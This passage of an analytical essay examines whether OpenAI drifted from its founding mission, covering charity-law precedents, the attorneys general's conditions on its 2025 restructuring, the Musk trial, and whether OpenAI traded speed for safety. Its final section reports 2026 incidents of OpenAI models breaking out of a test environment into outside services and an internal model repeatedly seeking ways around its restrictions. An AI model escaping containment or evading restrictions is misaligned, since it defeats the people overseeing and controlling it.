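California's courts have gone further. They treat all the assets of a corporation with solely charitable purposes as if held in trust for those purposes, even if no donor asked for that. Katz notes that some scholars doubt whether the older cases still apply after changes in nonprofit law. OpenAI is also a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so it is uncertain how closely a court judging it would follow the California cases. Those cases are still the clearest examples of judges deciding whether a charity had changed only its means.

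### The hospital that wanted to open clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit corporation closely tied to an order of Franciscan sisters, had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a company of hospital entrepreneurs for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The minimum rent was $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million after two years. The corporation kept its outpatient clinic and planned to spend a substantial part of the rent on more clinics, which would treat poor people for free in east and south central Los Angeles. The attorney general argued that this diverted charitable assets.

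The board replied that its purposes had always been broader than running a hospital. Its articles covered medical treatment "of every kind and character" and acts of Christian charity among the sick, and free clinics were both. In effect, the board argued that its purpose was to care for the sick and that the hospital was one way to do it. The trial judge upheld the lease.

The appeal judges disagreed in 1977. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, Kaus, writing for the court, was willing to assume that the clinics were a desirable use of the money, though he thought this irrelevant. The corporation could run clinics as well as a hospital, but it could not give up the main activity for which its founders had created it. It could keep its assets only if it kept running a hospital. Otherwise they would go to the charity next entitled to them.

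To work out the corporation's main activity, the judges looked beyond the wording of one clause. They considered its name, the absence of any reference to clinics in its articles, its 44 years of practice, what it had told the tax authorities and what it had told donors when asking for money. All of this indicated that its main activity was running a hospital.

They also upheld a ruling against the board's agreement to pay pensions to elderly sisters of the order, including some who had never worked at the hospital. The agreement settled a $16 million claim for past services that the trial judge had found baseless, so the case involved a benefit to insiders as well as a change of purpose.

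### The college that dropped osteopathy

The Queen of Angels judges relied on an earlier case about a medical college. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths, doctors who emphasize the muscles and skeleton and manual treatment, since 1914. In 1961 most of its trustees voted to take "osteopathic" out of its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them.

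The majority argued that the two kinds of medicine hardly differed, and that the articles allowed the college to teach every branch of the healing arts. The attorney general had already decided not to sue, because he thought the changes would not harm the public interest.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Traynor called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect". A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. He also held that the three trustees could sue without the attorney general's consent.

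The trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and California's Supreme Court revived it because the effect of the changes on the teaching was a question of fact. The court did not find that the college had broken its trust, and it left open whether cy près might have allowed a new purpose. The ruling is therefore good authority on which question to ask about a charity that has changed, but it doesn't show how a court would have answered it for the college.

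Courts elsewhere have sometimes read a charity's purpose more broadly. Brody describes an Illinois case in which a Methodist hospital corporation sold its Carbondale hospital to another nonprofit. The judges decided that the corporation's purpose was to run "hospitals" and that the town was incidental, so they saw no need for cy près. The buyer planned to keep the hospital open, which probably made the decision easier.

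### What the cases suggest about OpenAI

OpenAI's December 2024 plan closely resembled the Queen of Angels lease. In both, a charity proposed to hand its main activity to a business and spend its share of the proceeds on other good works. The hospital planned to fund free clinics, and OpenAI planned to fund health care, education and science. On Kaus's reasoning, the value of those causes would not have been a defence.

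OpenAI had an argument that the hospital lacked, though it was a weak one. The hospital's articles committed it to operating something, whereas OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure a result, which a charity can do by supervising others. OpenAI's Charter also counts helping someone else achieve that result as success. But under the 2024 plan the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers, which would have given it very little ability to supervise.

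The structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 is harder to classify, because the Foundation gave up much of its say in the business but stayed involved in it. A judge using Kaus's method would look at what OpenAI has told tax authorities and the public. On its tax form for 2022, according to a nonprofit-governance scholar writing in Claims Journal, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024 omits both "safely" and the words about financial return. Critics can cite the older wording, along with OpenAI's former commitment to reserve governance of AGI for the nonprofit, as evidence that independence from investors was part of the purpose. OpenAI can cite its 2019 warning that it might update its structure.

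If a court accepted that the structure was only a method, OpenAI would have a decent case under the deviation rule, since the founders didn't foresee the cost of computing and the old structure was making money harder to raise. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, noted that the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. However, OpenAI had agreed to that term, so it created part of the obstacle itself. It would also have to show that each change, including the removal of the profit caps, served the mission, and not just that the whole package pleased investors.

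If nonprofit control was part of the purpose, OpenAI's legal position is much weaker. By 2024 it had taken more than $13 billion from Microsoft with the nonprofit in charge and the profit caps in place, so the arrangement was evidently not impossible. OpenAI would have to argue that it had become impracticable at a scale of hundreds of billions. That would depend on what investors would have accepted, and showing that they preferred better terms would prove little.

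### What the attorneys general required

Attorneys general act for the public in cases like these because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too vague a group to bring a lawsuit. This is especially true of OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are all of humanity. In April 2025 a group of former employees, civic leaders and academics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They argued that OpenAI had not explained how its plan would advance its founding purpose. The New York judge found a similar fault with the Manhattan hospital's board.

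Under OpenAI's revised plan from May, the nonprofit would own less than half of the company, so it would need extra voting rights over how the company developed AI. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ProMarket she still wanted to know who would choose the directors and how the nonprofit's board would stay informed about the technology.

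The October conditions partly answered her. They leave appointments to the Foundation and entitle it to access the company's research, models and employees. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee cannot also sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties.

Other conditions let the two attorneys general monitor OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, which counted 20 concessions in the agreements OpenAI signed, reports that senior company executives must be available to meet officials at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights over the company, including a change to the company's mission. The officials can hire experts to examine such a transaction at OpenAI's expense.

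Several of the conditions are looser than they look. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the company's adoption of the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that unless the Charter is added, its promise to stop competing with another project and assist it does not legally bind the company. The safety committee's powers must match its earlier practice, which apparently depends on an unpublished document from September 2024.

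Not For Private Gain concludes that the attorneys general have a narrower legal role than before, since they supervise charities and this charity now controls less. But they may be more active in practice, because they have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings. That seems fair, though how active they are will depend on whether officials with many other responsibilities stay interested.

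The Claims Journal article is much harsher and calls the outcome a governance failure by the attorneys general as well as by OpenAI's board. It notes that when Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. The comparison only partly fits, because OpenAI had been selling investors a share of future profits since 2019, so the nonprofit did not have a whole business to convert.

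### What a decision not to object means

The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, but that was a decision about enforcement, not a ruling that OpenAI stayed true to its purpose. Under California's *Corporations Code section 7820*, the attorney general may tell a corporation in advance whether he will oppose a change as inconsistent with a charitable trust. Amending the articles does not by itself free the corporation's property from the trust. The section covers mutual benefit corporations, and the OpenAI Foundation is not one, but it illustrates how an official can decline to sue while the legal duty continues.

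An attorney general can also apply the wrong test, as Traynor found in the college case. He added that officials may not hear about misconduct, and that they tend to reserve burdensome lawsuits for serious public harm. In a 1991 passage that Brody quotes, Delaware's Supreme Court similarly said that enforcement depends on "the inclination and budget of a public official".

In OpenAI's case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at least described the right test. He said the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", whereas his predecessor had asked only about the public interest. But Bonta was describing a deal he had negotiated himself. His decision not to sue is modest evidence in OpenAI's favor, mainly because his office could demand information that outsiders could not. The many conditions he and his Delaware counterpart insisted on are evidence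 that they thought the earlier plan was inadequate.

### The Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit might have produced a ruling on the purpose itself. Musk was one of OpenAI's main early donors and later started a rival company, xAI. He sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else), and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He asked the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. Reports differ on how much money he sought. Free Press Journal gave $150 billion, and the San Francisco news site SFist gave $79 billion to $134 billion.

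OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed by 2018 that the organisation would probably need a for-profit arm and large investors. But OpenAI won by arguing that he had sued too late. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in 2024, so his claims were in time only if the limitation period began no earlier than 2021 for the first and 2022 for the second. He said he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known much sooner.

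On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. The separate question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money remained open.

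The court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached its mission. SFist nonetheless wrote that OpenAI had "clearly successfully" argued that the lawsuit was a case of sour grapes, and William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jurors found neither of these things. Musk was also wrong to write that the only remaining question was *when* Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, because the finding that he sued too late does not establish that his claim was valid.

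Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, said that the verdict had removed a worst-case scenario. That is reasonable to tell investors, who care whether a court will break up the company. But the verdict is almost no evidence about drift either way, because Musk would probably have sued just as late if OpenAI had behaved impeccably. The documents that came out at the trial, including Brockman's private journals, are more useful, mainly on whether insiders were candid and whether they benefited.

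Musk announced within hours that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A win there would most likely revive his claims but not settle them, because neither the jury nor the judge ruled on the merits. The attorneys general can still go to court if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them, and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware has said her office is "not shy" about doing so. If a court followed Traynor's reasoning, a dissenting Foundation director could sue as well.

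## Whether the ends stayed fixed while the means changed

No court has ruled on what OpenAI's purpose was, so anyone who wants to know whether it changed has to compare the documents. They can choose a dated text as the baseline, list the commitments OpenAI made in it, sort each one into end, constraint or means, and check which still hold. In the simplest version of this test, OpenAI passes if the end is the same and only the means have changed.

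### Seven commitments

The 2015 quotations in the table come from the founding announcement, as Conn copied it at the time, and the 2018 ones come from the Charter, which OpenAI still publishes. The information on present status comes mostly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which his office let the recapitalisation go ahead.

In Conn's copy, the sentence about distributing AI ends in "safely", but the version on OpenAI's present page lacks that word. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website one day after the launch, and there too the sentence ended in "safely". So OpenAI's page almost certainly had the word at first, and somebody removed it later.

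| Commitment | Founding words | Best sorted as | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to all humanity | "benefit humanity as a whole" (2015) | End | Kept. The Foundation and the company have the same mission, that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Safety | "as is possible safely" (2015) | Constraint, or part of the end | Mixed. The mission on the tax form lost the word "safely", but the company's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions |
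| Freedom from the need for financial return | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (2015) | Constraint | Gone. The company has shareholders, and its directors must weigh their interests |
| Nonprofit control | "As a non-profit, our aim is to build value for everyone" (2015) | Disputed | Weakened. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors but has lost much of its say in the business |
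| Open publication | researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" (2015) | Means | Weakened. OpenAI forecast less publishing in 2018 and had dropped its aim of sharing plans openly from its tax forms by 2020 |
| Avoiding concentration of power | avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" (2018) | Constraint | Kept in words. Altman restated it in 2026, but it is hard to check |
| Humanity before investors | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (2018) | Constraint | Narrowed. It holds in safety and security decisions only |

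People will argue most about how to sort OpenAI's commitments. A workable rule is that a commitment counts as a constraint if OpenAI offered it to outsiders as a reason to trust it. Financial independence qualifies, because the founders wrote that it would help them focus on doing good. Open publication is borderline. The name OpenAI advertised it, but the founders promised only to encourage it, and the reason OpenAI gave in 2018 for publishing less, safety and security, is connected to the end it pursues. Safety can be either a limit on how OpenAI works or part of what "benefit" means. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the mission was "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial", which makes safety part of the end.

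The verdict depends heavily on these choices. If financial independence, nonprofit control and the duty to humanity are all means, the table shows that OpenAI kept its end and changed several of its methods, which is adaptation. If they are constraints, OpenAI has dropped one and weakened the other two.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

The 2015 announcement is the strictest baseline. It contains all seven commitments in some form, including the founders' wish for AI to be "broadly and evenly distributed" and their promise to build value for everyone "rather than shareholders". Measured against it, OpenAI has kept its original goal, given up its independence from financial return and loosened most of its other commitments.

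OpenAI shows much less drift when measured against its certificate of incorporation, although its incorporator signed it only three days before the announcement. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes a copy. The corporation's specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The certificate doesn't mention AGI, safety or concentration of power. It says the corporation would try to open-source its technology "when applicable", which would allow it to refuse in almost any case. A foundation that owns shares in an AI company and makes grants arguably fits this purpose better than the laboratory OpenAI ran.

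The certificate's only strict terms concern money. The corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. A critic who used the certificate as a baseline would have to show that somebody had gained improperly, which would have little to do with the mission.

The Charter doesn't mention nonprofit status or freedom from financial return. OpenAI published it eleven months before creating its for-profit company, and already expected to need "substantial resources". Anyone who uses the Charter as the baseline will therefore miss the largest structural changes, and will see the decline in publishing as something the Charter predicted. They will still find that the duty to humanity has narrowed.

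Both sides use the 2018 wording of the mission as their baseline, without quite saying so. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that the founders had adopted the mission of "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". The critics' open letter quotes nearly the same words as the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. The 2015 certificate doesn't contain them, so the letter must be quoting a later amendment. Using the 2018 wording as the baseline favours OpenAI, which has repeated it ever since.

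None of the three baselines is inherently correct. The announcement is the best guide to what OpenAI promised the public, the certificate carries the most legal weight, and the Charter is the text that OpenAI made its investors accept. A finding deserves more confidence if it holds whichever baseline is used, and one finding nearly does. In all three texts private interests rank below the public's, whereas the company's directors must now balance the two in most decisions. The certificate supports this finding least, because it binds only the nonprofit.

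### The argument over nonprofit control

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) is the fullest statement of the view that OpenAI's structure was always a means to its mission. OpenAI's lawyers wrote it in May to answer nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations who had asked California to protect the charity's assets. They say that the mission has remained OpenAI's "North Star", and that the founders chose a charity because they thought it was the most effective way to pursue that mission and expected donations to pay for the work.

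Then the costs grew. The lawyers wrote that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By 2025 Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest insisted that it change its structure promptly. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI couldn't compete, companies with no charitable mission would end up with AGI. Altman made a similar point in a May 2025 letter to staff, which OpenAI published, writing that the founders had started with no detailed idea of how they would accomplish the mission.

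The lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, the charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's critics object to outside shareholders, and Mozilla's company has none.

The critics distinguish building AGI from making sure that it goes well. Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes Brockman's remark that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The founders worried that Google, a company answerable to shareholders, would build AGI first. On this view, they made OpenAI a nonprofit to keep AGI from having that kind of owner. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

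In May 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused" on its mission. The safeguards he listed were nonprofit control, directors with a duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors, capped profits, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Nineteen months later OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit's control, which most of the other safeguards depended on. The signatories asked why safeguards that were important to the mission in 2023 had become obstacles to it in 2024. They also argued that the 2024 plan would change who could enforce the mission. An attorney general can hold a charity's directors to their duty to the public, but only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance its interests, and shareholders would mostly sue for more profit.

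A group of former OpenAI employees sided with the critics in a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. They called nonprofit control "a crucial part" of OpenAI's overall strategy, said it helped the organisation attract and keep talented people, and described it as a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission. In OpenAI's letter, its own lawyers used these quotations to praise the 2019 structure.

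The words "strategy" and "safeguard" do not describe an end. But if people took jobs at OpenAI partly because a nonprofit controlled it, then nonprofit control was more than an internal arrangement that management could replace, and it counts as a constraint under the rule about reasons for trust. OpenAI had also offered it as a reason for trust to Congress and to the donors who gave $130.5 million.

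Two documents from 2015 also treat OpenAI's goal and its structure as separate. In the announcement, the founders wrote that they believed "the goal and the structure are right". In an email reprinted in Not for Private Gain, Altman suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", which makes common ownership the aim and the nonprofit the means. The critics' strongest claim, that control is part of the purpose itself, therefore goes somewhat too far. OpenAI's claim that control was merely a tool fits the evidence less well, because OpenAI told Congress that control "ensures" a result and then proposed giving it up without showing what would achieve that result instead.

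Much of the dispute depends on whether OpenAI's mission is to *build* AGI that benefits humanity or to *ensure* that AGI benefits humanity. If the end is to build it, OpenAI needs whatever capital that requires, and its structure has to suit investors. If the end is to ensure the benefit, building is only one means, and the Charter allows for helping someone else instead. OpenAI has used both verbs. According to Gioino, its tax forms for 2021 to 2023 gave the mission as to "build" general-purpose AI, while the 2024 form used "ensure". The lawyers' letter uses "ensuring" for the founding mission but later says the mission will remain "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's case for restructuring is much stronger if building AGI is the end rather than a means.

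Even if OpenAI must build AGI, its argument works only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building it than with Google building it. The founders' reason for believing this in 2015 was that Google served shareholders and OpenAI didn't. That reason gets weaker each time OpenAI loosens a constraint to keep up with its rivals. The Foundation's powers over safety preserve part of the difference, so the argument is still somewhat persuasive, but less than it was in 2019.

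The critics' argument also has a weak point. The open letter claims that no amount of money would advance the purpose more than control over one of the world's leading AI companies, which assumes that OpenAI would stay a leading company without the money. Control over a laboratory that had fallen years behind would be worth much less to the public.

Some critics think the Foundation's control still means little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, who called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within days, so the episode supports Weissman's view more than it undercuts it.

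### A mission that almost nothing violates

OpenAI's end has stayed the same in every baseline partly because it is so general. OpenAI can serve humanity by making ChatGPT free, which spreads access, or by charging for it, which pays for research. Holding back a model and releasing it also both count as serving the mission. OpenAI at first held back the weights of GPT-2 (the numbers that make the model work) because it feared the effects on society. In *Our principles*, Altman calls that worry misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to release its models in stages.

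The same document attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power and its data centres around the world to a belief in "universal prosperity". The Decoder, an AI news site, read the principles as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. That reading may be unfair to Altman, who may well believe what he wrote, but a cynical founder could have written the same thing.

OpenAI also defends its continuity by describing its goal more abstractly. It said that the mission's wording and its approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity", as Gioino reports. Most charities could describe their goal the same way. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, noticed that the 2024 tax form widened "humanity" to "all of humanity" while deleting almost everything else, including the limits on that goal.

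OpenAI has a good case that ChatGPT fits its founding aims. In 2015 the founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", and a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for their own purposes is fairly close to that. A vague mission can still be sincere, and some of OpenAI's conduct fits the original text well.

### What OpenAI's own language shows

Since the mission statement reveals so little, one could look at everything else OpenAI publishes. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications that mention ethics, dated December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and manually read the documents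 that mentioned ethics. The table shows some of their counts for the website.

| Concept | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Benefit to humanity | 0 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 10 |

Only 16 of the 424 web articles used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. It appeared in a larger share of research publications, 31 of 180, but mostly in passing. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety, diverged considerably from its initial mission, and engaged in "ethics washing", the use of ethical talk as a cover.

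Wilfley and colleagues' counts don't support their claim of divergence. The word "ethics" doesn't appear on the website from 2015 to 2018, or in the founding announcement or the Charter, so OpenAI can't have drifted from using it. They also write that OpenAI "increasingly omits" the language of ethics, but its few mentions peaked in 2024.

The rise in talk about safety is hard to interpret too. The yearly figures are raw totals, so they can grow just because OpenAI publishes more. Wilfley and colleagues did not compare OpenAI with any other AI company, and they recognise that their English-language collection is a snapshot of what OpenAI chose to publish. If OpenAI edited or deleted an article before they collected it, as it evidently did with the founding announcement, their data would not include the original wording. The collection also ends before the recapitalisation.

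Their most useful finding is that key words changed meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, when it mainly meant the rule by which a program chooses its next action. It appeared 122 times in 2024, when it often meant rules for people, as in "usage policy". "Safety" also shifted, from research problems and testing software called Safety Gym towards committees, checks and compliance. A laboratory that starts selling products to the public would probably make that shift whether or not it had drifted. Still, the shift shows that a commitment can keep the same wording for ten years while its meaning changes.

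### Two ways to sharpen the test

One fix is to ask what conduct the stated end would rule out. OpenAI's mission statement rules out an AGI that benefits only some people, but very little that a company might do before AGI exists. Selling shares, charging for access, keeping models secret and taking military contracts are all compatible with it. OpenAI drew criticism for a deal with the Pentagon, but Altman had already written that he wanted "democratic AI" to win over authoritarian AI.

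The repair works better on OpenAI's more specific statements. When Altman explained in 2017 why OpenAI was a nonprofit, he ruled out making decisions to benefit shareholders. The company's directors must now weigh shareholders' interests except on safety matters, which clearly contradicts what he said. But his remark binds OpenAI much less than its Charter does, and he made it before OpenAI had any shareholders. In 2020 he said it would be "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to capture all the value that AGI might create, but nobody can yet check OpenAI's conduct against that.

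Under the California Attorney General's agreement, OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. The reports would be a real test if OpenAI named in advance the results that would count as falling short, because without those criteria almost any year will look like progress.

The other repair is to count a broken constraint as drift even when the end hasn't changed, since a breach is much easier to check. By this standard OpenAI has drifted, because it gave up its freedom from the need to generate financial return in 2019, and in 2025 it narrowed its duty to humanity and weakened nonprofit control.

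This rule can be too rigid, because a constraint may come to damage the end it was meant to protect. If OpenAI had promised to publish everything and then discovered an easy way to make a dangerous virus, keeping the promise would have betrayed the mission. It is fairer to presume that a broken constraint is drift unless OpenAI can show that the constraint was blocking the end and that the company gave up no more of it than necessary.

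OpenAI has a decent defense of its 2019 changes. It couldn't raise enough in donations, and it replaced financial independence with nonprofit control and a duty to put the mission before investors in every decision. Its defense of the 2025 changes is weaker because directors' duties did not have to be divided. In a follow-up letter on the revised plan of May 2025, Not for Private Gain pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against other interests only by default. The company could give the mission priority in its certificate of incorporation, as OpenAI had already done in the operating agreement of its existing business.

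OpenAI later wrote that priority into the new company's certificate, but only for safety and security. So ordinary shares can coexist with a duty to put the mission first, and OpenAI could have kept the old constraint beyond those areas. In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers blamed the fundraising trouble on the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity" and didn't claim that any investor had objected to the directors' duty to the mission, though investors might have refused to accept that duty across the whole business.

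## Whether OpenAI gave up speed or computing power for safety

Delaying a model for safety is expensive, so a delay is better evidence about OpenAI's mission than anything the company has written. Business customers who want the strongest model can switch fairly easily to competitors such as Google and Anthropic. A company that still cared about safety would be more likely to accept an avoidable delay than one that had stopped caring.

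Companies also slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with a mission. An airline that grounds its fleet after a crash may be thinking of its passengers or of its insurers, and the planes stay on the ground either way. Four conditions remove most of the other explanations:

1. The company bore a real cost in time, computing power or sales. Holding back a model that doesn't work yet costs nothing.
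2. It gave a mission reason at the time. A reason that first appears years later may be a flattering reconstruction.
3. Nobody outside could have forced the decision. An order from a regulator or a court fails this condition outright, and strong official pressure fails it in part, since companies sometimes act early to head off a rule.
4. No commercial motive explains the decision equally well. Launches also slip because a product has bugs or because customers might sue.

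Few decisions fully meet all four. A decision that fails one is weaker evidence of adaptation, not evidence of drift. Evidence of drift comes from occasions when OpenAI could have given up speed or computing power for safety and chose not to.

### The record before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by when it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI chose to wait without being told to, and it gave its reason on the first day. But it had nothing to sell in 2019, so it lost little in those nine months except the goodwill of researchers who thought it was exaggerating. Some of them suspected a publicity stunt, and the delay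 did attract press coverage.

GPT-4 is a better case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023, selling a weaker model in the meantime. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, partly because it worried that a race between laboratories would lower safety standards. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave.

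Much of that work also made GPT-4 more useful. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and refuses harmful ones, so a purely commercial company might have spent many of the same months on this work. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot, which had opened to users in February, was already running on the model. According to the system card, OpenAI had hired forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the race. They expected a further six-month delay to slow the race, but OpenAI launched anyway.

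OpenAI treated GPT-4o very differently in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to keep a launch date of 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. Staff were reportedly invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk more widely, from months to days for a new model. OpenAI credited automated tests for the speed, which may be partly true, but automation doesn't explain why OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's tests to a launch date it had already set.

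OpenAI made a specific promise about computing power for safety. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

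OpenAI never explained whether the team would get its share evenly or mostly in the fourth year, so a defender could say that it broke up the team before the promise fell due. That defence is weak because OpenAI did not announce that anyone else would inherit the allocation. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed stock of computing power from July 2023. If OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. According to Fortune, OpenAI declined to provide even that, which is close to a direct observation of other work crowding out safety.

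In a smaller case, OpenAI did give up some speed for safety. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to allow more safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had it. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks late. No incident prompted the delay and nobody ordered it, but the model was free, so OpenAI lost no direct sales.

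### What OpenAI promised to do about rivals

The largest sacrifice OpenAI has promised is in its Charter, which pledges to stop competing with a careful, like-minded rival that nears AGI first and to assist it instead. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on this pledge. It came closest to acting on it in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, according to press reports at the time. Anthropic declined. The directors aren't known to have cited the Charter, and they had another possible motive, since they needed a new chief executive.

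The promise is hard to trigger because it depends on how close a rival is to AGI, and there is no agreed definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the definitions that AI companies use. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind's refers to most cognitive tasks. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, prefers the term "transformative AI", which he says arrives when AI agents could be hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. According to leaked documents, OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

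Fletcher and Khan observe that such a threshold in the Microsoft contract may reward delay and vagueness. The Charter creates a stronger version of the same incentive, because OpenAI would have to stop competing with Anthropic if it concluded that Anthropic would build AGI first and had a better-than-even chance of doing so within two years. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values. It has never invoked the promise, but for these reasons that is weak evidence of anything. OpenAI could reasonably say in late 2026 that no rival is clearly ahead of it. That claim would be easier to believe if OpenAI had published in advance what evidence would change its mind.

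OpenAI added a second clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, which sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

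A decent argument for this clause is that once a rival has released a dangerous system to the public, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding a similar one and loses customers to the less careful company. The argument against it is that several companies could each reason this way and loosen their safeguards one after another, each staying slightly stricter than the company before it. Even if each company checks that its own change adds little risk, the increases can still add up.

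The two clauses don't contradict each other, because the Charter deals with a careful rival and the framework with a careless one. Neither covers a rival about as careful and as fast as OpenAI, which is a fair description of Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By that summer neither company had promised to slow down just because the other was close behind.

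### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That month OpenAI also described an internal model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. The company had paused internal use of that model.

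On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next main model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It tightened its controls and halted Astra work that did not meet them. Astra was not involved in the July breaches. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

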